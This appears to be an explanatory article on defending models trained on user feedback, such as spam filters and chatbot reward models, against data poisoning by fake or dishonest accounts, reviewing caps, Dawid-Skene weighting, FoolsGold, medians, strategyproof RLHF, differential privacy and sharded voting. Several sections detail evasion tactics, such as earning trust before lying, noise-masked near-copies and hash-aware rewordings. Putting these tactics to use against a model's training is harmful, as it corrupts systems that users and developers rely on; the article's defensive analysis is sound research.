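A developer can keep all of an account's labels and limit their total weight, whereas a rate limit discards any labels beyond a quota. The simplest weight limit gives one account's labels on an item a combined weight of at most one, so if an account votes 100 times for the same answer, each vote has a weight of 0.01.

In the earlier comparison, 70 raters preferred answer A and 30 preferred B. If one account adds 100 votes for B, the rule counts them as one vote, so the result is 70 to 31 instead of 70 to 130. A's lead in fitted score falls only from 0.85 to 0.81. But if 100 accounts each vote once for B, none exceeds the limit, so the result is 70 to 130 and B leads by 0.62.

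### Caps across items

Near-copies get around a per-item limit, just as they get around a per-input rate limit. The developer can therefore also limit an account's total weight in one training run. If that limit is 5 and an account submits 200 near-copies, each gets a weight of 0.025. This works without detecting the near-copies, which is its main advantage over deduplication.

An honest user who labels 200 different emails also gets a weight of only 0.025 on each. This is less strict than a rate limit, since the model still trains on all 200 emails, but each has little influence. A less strict rule would let an account's total weight grow with the square root of its number of labels, so that 200 labels would have a total weight of about 14. A developer who trains on small random batches could also draw an account at random and then draw one of its labels. Every account would then have the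 same influence on average, however many labels it had submitted.

Under all these rules, an attacker gains weight by splitting labels among accounts. With the square-root rule, 100 labels have a total weight of 10 if they come from one account and 100 if they come from 100 accounts. Removing this advantage would require an account's weight to grow at least in proportion to its number of labels, which would mean having no cap. A cap, like a rate limit, therefore works only to the extent that additional accounts are hard or expensive to get.

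### Weighting by track record

Caps apply equally to careful and careless contributors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to tell them apart when nobody knows the right answers. Their method, developed for errors in patient records, estimates each observer's error rates from the observations alone. Crowdsourcing services, which pay many online workers to label the same items, have since widely adopted it.

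For spam reports, the method gives each account k a number α, the chance that it labels a spam email correctly, and a number β, the chance that it labels a good email correctly. It also uses p, the share of all emails that are spam. The program starts from a rough guess, such as the majority label on each email, and then repeats two steps.

In the first step, it calculates the probability ω that each email is spam:

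ω = A / (A + B)

A is p multiplied by α for each account that labelled the email "spam" and by (1 − α) for each account that labelled it "not spam." B is (1 − p) multiplied by (1 − β) for each "spam" label and by β for each "not spam" label.

In the second step, the program treats these probabilities as correct and updates the other numbers. With x = 1 for a "spam" label and x = 0 for "not spam," and with the sums for α and β running over the emails that account k labelled, the updates are:

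- p = average of ω over all emails
- α = Σ (ω × x) / Σ ω
- β = Σ [(1 − ω) × (1 − x)] / Σ (1 − ω)

α becomes the share of probable spam that the account labelled as spam. The program stops when the values converge, then labels an email as spam if ω is above 0.5.

If an account is equally reliable on both kinds of email, its label changes the log-odds of spam by ln[α/(1 − α)]:

| Estimated reliability | Effect of a "spam" label on the log-odds |
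|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

An account that always contradicts honest users ends up with a reliability near zero, so its labels count in reverse and support the honest users' labels.

An attacker can respond by earning trust first. One who labels 95 emails correctly and lies about five has a reliability of about 95%, so each lie outweighs the correct labels of two honest users who are each 80% reliable. If the lies win on those five emails, the next round of estimation treats them as correct, which raises the attacker's reliability further and lowers that of the users who were right. Extra accounts also help the attacker, because the formula multiplies their factors together as if each account had judged the email independently.

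### An attack that earns trust

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, automated this strategy. Their program chose the malicious workers' labels to try to maximise the number of changed results plus the sum of those workers' α and β. It alternated between running Dawid and Skene's method on the current labels and adjusting the malicious ones to increase that total. As a result, the malicious workers agreed with honest workers on items where they were unlikely to change the result and lied on items where they had a better chance.

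The researchers tested the attack on three sets of labels from real crowdsourcing workers, adding simulated malicious workers to each.

| Task | Items | Honest workers | Honest labels per item | Results changed with 27% malicious workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile genuine? | 2,134 | 64 | 8 | Nearly 50% |
| Do two descriptions match the same product? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | No more than 30% |
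| Is this tweet positive about a company? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | About 2% at most |

On the smile data, workers who always lied or answered at random had only a marginal effect. With the disguised attack, two malicious workers changed more than 10% of the results by giving 250 labels each, slightly fewer than the average honest worker gave. When 5% of the workers were malicious, their estimated reliability was high compared with honest workers', so removing the lowest-rated workers would mostly have removed honest ones.

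Having twenty labels per tweet probably helped protect the tweet results. But the product task had both fewer labels per item and fewer changed results than the smile task, so the number of labels can't be the only factor. How much honest workers agree presumably matters too.

The attacker in these tests knew every honest label, which is unrealistic for most services. The attack still beat the simpler strategies when the attacker knew the labels on only 30% of the items. This attack aimed to change as many results as possible. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) also reports an attack that targets items the attacker chooses, and it too worked with partial knowledge.

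Dawid and Skene's method is poorly suited to chatbot ratings. Most answers get only one rating, so there is no other rating to compare it with. The method also assumes that each item has a correct label. If 70% of raters consistently prefer long answers and 30% consistently prefer short ones, it will treat the minority as nearly always wrong and count their votes for short answers as evidence for the long ones. This is worse for the minority than a majority vote, in which their votes would have no effect on the result.

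### Accounts that push the same way

Labels chosen for the same purpose push a model in the same direction, even if the labelled texts differ. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, used this to build a defence called FoolsGold. In federated learning, each participant trains the model on private data and sends the server an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more examples. Fung and colleagues note that an attacker can inflate this weight by cloning a dataset.

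In an experiment on handwritten digits, two fake participants were enough to corrupt a model trained with ten honest ones. Each honest participant held images of a different digit. One fake participant with ones labelled as sevens made the model misread 36% of ones as sevens, and two made it misread 96%. Only one honest participant held any ones, so the two fakes outweighed all the honest data on that digit.

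FoolsGold adds up the updates each participant has sent so far and measures the cosine similarity between every two totals. This is 1 if the totals point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A participant's score, s, is 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else. The server rescales the scores so that the highest is 1, and then calculates a weight:

weight = κ × (ln[s / (1 − s)] + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1

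With κ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a participant with a score below 0.38 has no influence and one above 0.62 keeps full influence.

FoolsGold includes a pardoning step because an honest participant may happen to resemble a fake one. Suppose an honest participant's highest similarity is 0.5, to a fake participant that has a similarity of 0.99 to another fake. FoolsGold multiplies the 0.5 by 0.5/0.99, which lowers it to about 0.25 and restores the honest participant's full weight.

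The defence stopped an attack by 990 fake participants against ten honest ones. Adding more fake participants made detection easier because there were more similar updates to find. The defence did worst against a lone attacker, because there were no accomplices sending similar updates. In one such test, it mistook an honest participant for the attacker's accomplice and penalised it. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining the defence with a filter for unusual updates.

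An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works can disguise near-copies of an update. One fake account adds random noise to its update and another subtracts the same noise, so the two look different but their sum is unchanged. This worked when FoolsGold compared all the model's parameters but failed when it compared only the most influential 10% or fewer, because the attacker can't change those freely without weakening the attack. Fake accounts can also check how similar their updates are and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is low. At the strictest threshold described, this took at least ten fake accounts for each honest participant with opposing data. Fung and colleagues concede that an informed attacker with enough accounts can defeat FoolsGold.

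It is harder to protect honest contributors who agree with one another. When honest participants all held random samples of the same images, the attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Their updates differed because each came from different small batches of data. But if a million people each contributed a single example by reporting the same spam email, their updates would be identical, and FoolsGold would reduce their weight to zero if anyone else's updates differed. Pardoning wouldn't help them, since they would all be equally similar to one another.

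*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also found FoolsGold much more resistant to fake participants than plain averaging. It describes federated learning as hard to scale to many participants, and offers a version of FoolsGold that works without a central server.

### Medians

Another approach is to limit the influence of extreme scores, without comparing contributors with one another. If 100 people give a video a score of 0 and one person gives it 1,000, the mean rises to 9.9 but the median stays at 0. The difference matters less for thumbs up and thumbs down, since no single vote can be extreme. Medians help when contributors can choose how large a score to give, or when the developer calculates a separate set of scores for each person.

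Even a median can give one person too much influence. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out that on a large platform some items will have no honest ratings, and the first attacker to rate such an item sets its median. The median is also sensitive to a single vote when raters are divided. If 50 people give a score of 0 and 50 give 10, one more vote can make the median 0 or 10.

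One of the researchers, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge which online videos deserve to be recommended. Such a platform has far more videos than any volunteer can rate. The researchers wanted a voting method in which removing all of one voter's ratings changes no item's score by more than a chosen amount, L. With such a method, F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L.

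Their basic tool is a regularised median, the value z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter n's score for the item. Each voter pulls z toward their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. If all the voters are on the same side of z, the forces balance at L times the number of voters.

If each account can move a score by at most L = 0.1, an attacker who gives an unrated item a score of 1,000 moves it only to 0.1. But five honest people who think the item deserves a 2 can raise it only to 0.5, and it takes 20 of them to reach 2. The limit therefore protects items with few raters by keeping their scores close to neutral, even when honest raters are right. An attacker with 100 accounts can still move a score by 10, because the limit applies to each account, not each person.

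People also use rating scales differently, so Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, first rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then compares them with other voters' scores on shared items to find a common scale and starting point, and finally takes the regularised median. One voter's influence can spread through all these steps, so each step uses only a seventh of the allowance L.

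Mehestan also has a guarantee of accuracy. If all voters agree apart from their use of the scale, it recovers their common opinion under two conditions. Every two voters must have rated at least two of the same items, and each must have given those two items different scores. Every item must also have more than N₀ raters, where

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L = 0.1, this gives 1,280 raters per item, which is enough for the proof but may be more than the method needs. Halving L doubles the number of raters.

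People who rate only one item have almost no influence in Mehestan. It can't rescale a single score to a range, so it sets the score to zero and then shifts it to roughly the average of other voters' scores for that item, whatever the person thought. Most users of a "report spam" button would be in this position.

Even an ordinary median reduces a minority's influence. If 70 people give an item 0 and 30 give it 10, the mean is 3 but the median is 0, and the median would still be 0 if the 30 had given it 1 or 1,000. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that majorities aren't fully protected either, because no method with their limit on each voter's influence can always recover an opinion shared by most active voters when ratings are sparse.

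The main experiments used artificial data, with 150 voters and 300 items. The malicious voters were copies spread over several accounts, all submitting the same random scores. With L = 0.1, the method was more robust to these voters than with no limit, and it lost only a little accuracy when there was no attack. However, when voters rated very few items, it did worse than a simpler method that stretched each person's scores and took the median.

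### Labellers who exaggerate

Legitimate labellers, not just outsiders with fake accounts, can distort a preference model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labellers who misreport their preferences to get a chatbot they like better. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting.

A single labeller can provably make one existing method for combining different people's preferences fail almost completely. In one example, the labeller disagrees with everyone else and greatly exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. The method then chooses behaviour that suits this labeller and is nearly worthless on average.

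Making a method fully strategyproof also limits how well it can satisfy the labellers. With k labellers, any such method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two candidates. Both kinds of rule can give terrible results for everyone else.

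Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves labellers only a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each labeller's comparisons, with one weight per feature of an answer, and takes the median of each weight across labellers, so an exaggerated weight has no more effect than one just above the median. To allow for uncertainty in the medians, it chooses the behaviour that does best under their least favourable plausible values.

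The guarantee assumes that the chatbot's behaviour can vary along each feature independently, and it needs a great deal of data from each labeller. One part of the bound on lost satisfaction grows as k × √(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. With 100 labellers and ten features, and leaving out constants, this falls below 1 only when each labeller has made more than 100,000 comparisons. The method might do better in practice than the bound suggests, but a user who rates three answers a month provides very little information.

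Corruption-robust RLHF makes no assumption about why the data is wrong. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues consider an attacker who can manipulate a fixed share of the samples, including both answers and judgements, while Bukharin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues consider attackers who only reverse preferences. These guarantees depend on the share of poisoned samples, which one busy account can keep increasing unless the developer also caps its weight.

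### Differential privacy and groups of copies

Differential privacy adds random noise to training so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. This also limits how much a poisoned record can affect the model. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

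If the unit of protection is one labelled input, the guarantee weakens quickly as copies accumulate. Each added copy can multiply the probability of a given training outcome by up to e^ε, so the limit for k copies is e^(kε). For example, if ε is 0.1 and training without an attack has a 1% chance of producing a filter that passes a certain spam email, ten copies can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%.

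| False copies | Limit on the increase | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 40 | 55 times | 55% |
| 80 | 2,981 times | No useful limit |

The developer should therefore apply the protection to each contributor, counting everything from one account as a single record. The limit is then e^ε whether the account sends one label, 80 copies or 80 near-copies, though ten accounts still raise it to e^(10ε).

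Protecting whole accounts requires a cap on how far each account can move the result, plus enough noise to hide a movement of that size. Allouah and colleagues note that their voting method can provide differential privacy if it adds noise in proportion to L. For a single score, the standard recipe adds noise with an average size of L/ε. If L and ε are both 0.1, the average noise is 1, ten times the most any one voter could move the score, so an item with only a few honest raters would be hard to tell from a neutral one.

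### A vote among many models

A developer can also confine each poisoned example to a small part of the system. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate shards, train one classifier on each, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. A hash of each training example determines its shard, so adding or removing an example changes only one classifier.

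If the winning class c has n_c votes, the result is certain to survive

⌊(n_c − max over other classes c′ of (n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋

additions or removals. The outer brackets mean rounding down. A tie goes to the class with the lower number, so t is 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower number than the winner and 0 otherwise. With 100 shards and a vote of 70 to 30, the prediction survives 20 changes if it would win a tie and 19 if it would lose one. Changing the label of an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

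Exact copies have the same hash, so they all go to the same shard. An attacker who submits 80 copies can change at most one of the 100 votes. Levine and Feizi define the training data as a set, in which identical examples count only once.

Near-copies have different hashes, so they spread over many shards. If each flips the classifier it reaches, the attacker needs 21 flips to turn a vote of 70 to 30 into 49 to 51. With random placement, that takes about 35 near-copies on average, because some land in shards whose classifiers already vote the attacker's way or have been flipped by an earlier near-copy. An attacker who knows the hash function can test rewordings privately and submit only 21, each of which flips a different classifier.

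Identical reports from honest users also share a shard. If a million people report the same spam email, all the reports go to one classifier and none go to the other 99. Hashing the account ID instead of the email would spread these reports across all the shards. It would also keep each account's near-copies in one shard, so the guarantee would cover about 20 malicious accounts instead of 20 malicious examples.

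Splitting the data leaves each classifier with fewer examples to learn from, whichever hash the developer uses. With 100 shards, each classifier learns from 1% of the examples. If a small company appears in ten honest emails, at least 90 of the classifiers train on none of those emails. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 added or removed examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small photographs, they could guarantee at least half against nine.

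Splitting the training data among several classifiers worked better against attackers who can change labels but not inputs. In that case, each classifier learns from all the inputs but uses only its own shard's labels. This version protected half of the digit predictions against more than 600 changed labels, or 1% of the total, with accuracy above 93%. On CIFAR-10, it protected half of the predictions against more than 300 changed labels. It doesn't suit a service where outsiders write the emails or prompts as well as the labels.

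Later researchers varied how they assigned examples to the classifiers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging, in which classifiers learn from random subsets that can overlap, and more structured variants. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting among shards is close to the best possible defence if a conjecture about the minimum data needed to learn a prediction is true and the classifiers learn as much as possible from limited data. These defences are hard to apply to large language models because training 100 copies takes a lot of compute, and models that write free text have no short list of classes to vote on.

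### Attackers who adapt during training

Most of these guarantees assume that the attacker prepares all the poisoned data in advance. On a service that retrains continually, the attacker can watch how the model changes and adjust the next submission. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the damage such an attacker can do.

They model training as a sequence of steps, each using one example. With a fixed probability ε (here a poisoning rate, not the privacy setting), the attacker chooses that example from an allowed set, knowing everything that has happened so far. Let θ be the model's parameters before a step, θ′ the parameters after it, and ℓ(θ) the harm the attacker wants to maximise. For any function λ of the parameters, the average harm in the long run can't exceed

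the highest value, over all θ and all allowed poisoned examples, of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

E stands for the average over the randomness of the step. Once training has settled into a steady pattern, λ has the same average before and after a step, so the two λ terms cancel on average and only the harm remains. An average can't be greater than the maximum, so the maximum is a limit on the average harm. The developer can choose λ to make this limit as low as possible, then choose training settings that lower it further.

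This holds for any training algorithm, but the maximum harm is usually too hard to calculate. Bose and colleagues calculated it for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. In image tests with 1% to 5% poisoned examples, every attack they tried did less harm than this maximum.

Bose and colleagues also tested a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot answers with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. An existing language model, BERT, converted each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model learned to predict the scores from those numbers. Some choices of learning rate and regularisation left the linear model much more vulnerable than other choices did, according to both the calculated limit and the simulated attacks. They leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work, so the result doesn't cover the preference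 models that companies use for chatbots.

They suggest that ε could represent a small fraction of malicious users in a large population, which is right only if every user is equally likely to supply the next example. If the developer draws labels at random, an account that submitted 1,000 copies of a label is drawn 1,000 times as often as an account that submitted one label. If the developer instead draws an account at random and then one of its labels, ε equals the share of malicious accounts, however many copies each one submits.

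### The size of the tests

All these experiments were small compared with a deployed service. Dawid and Skene's method is widely used, but Miao and colleagues attacked it with at most 176 honest workers. Fung and colleagues used between ten and 50 honest participants. Levine and Feizi trained on tens of thousands of images, but the images weren't linked to contributors, so the tests couldn't show what happens when some people submit thousands of examples and most submit one. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved their guarantees mathematically.

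The number of contributors matters most for methods that compare contributors with one another. FoolsGold took less than 1.5 seconds to run with 50 participants, who form 1,225 pairs, but a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. These methods also have little to compare when an account has submitted only one or two labels.
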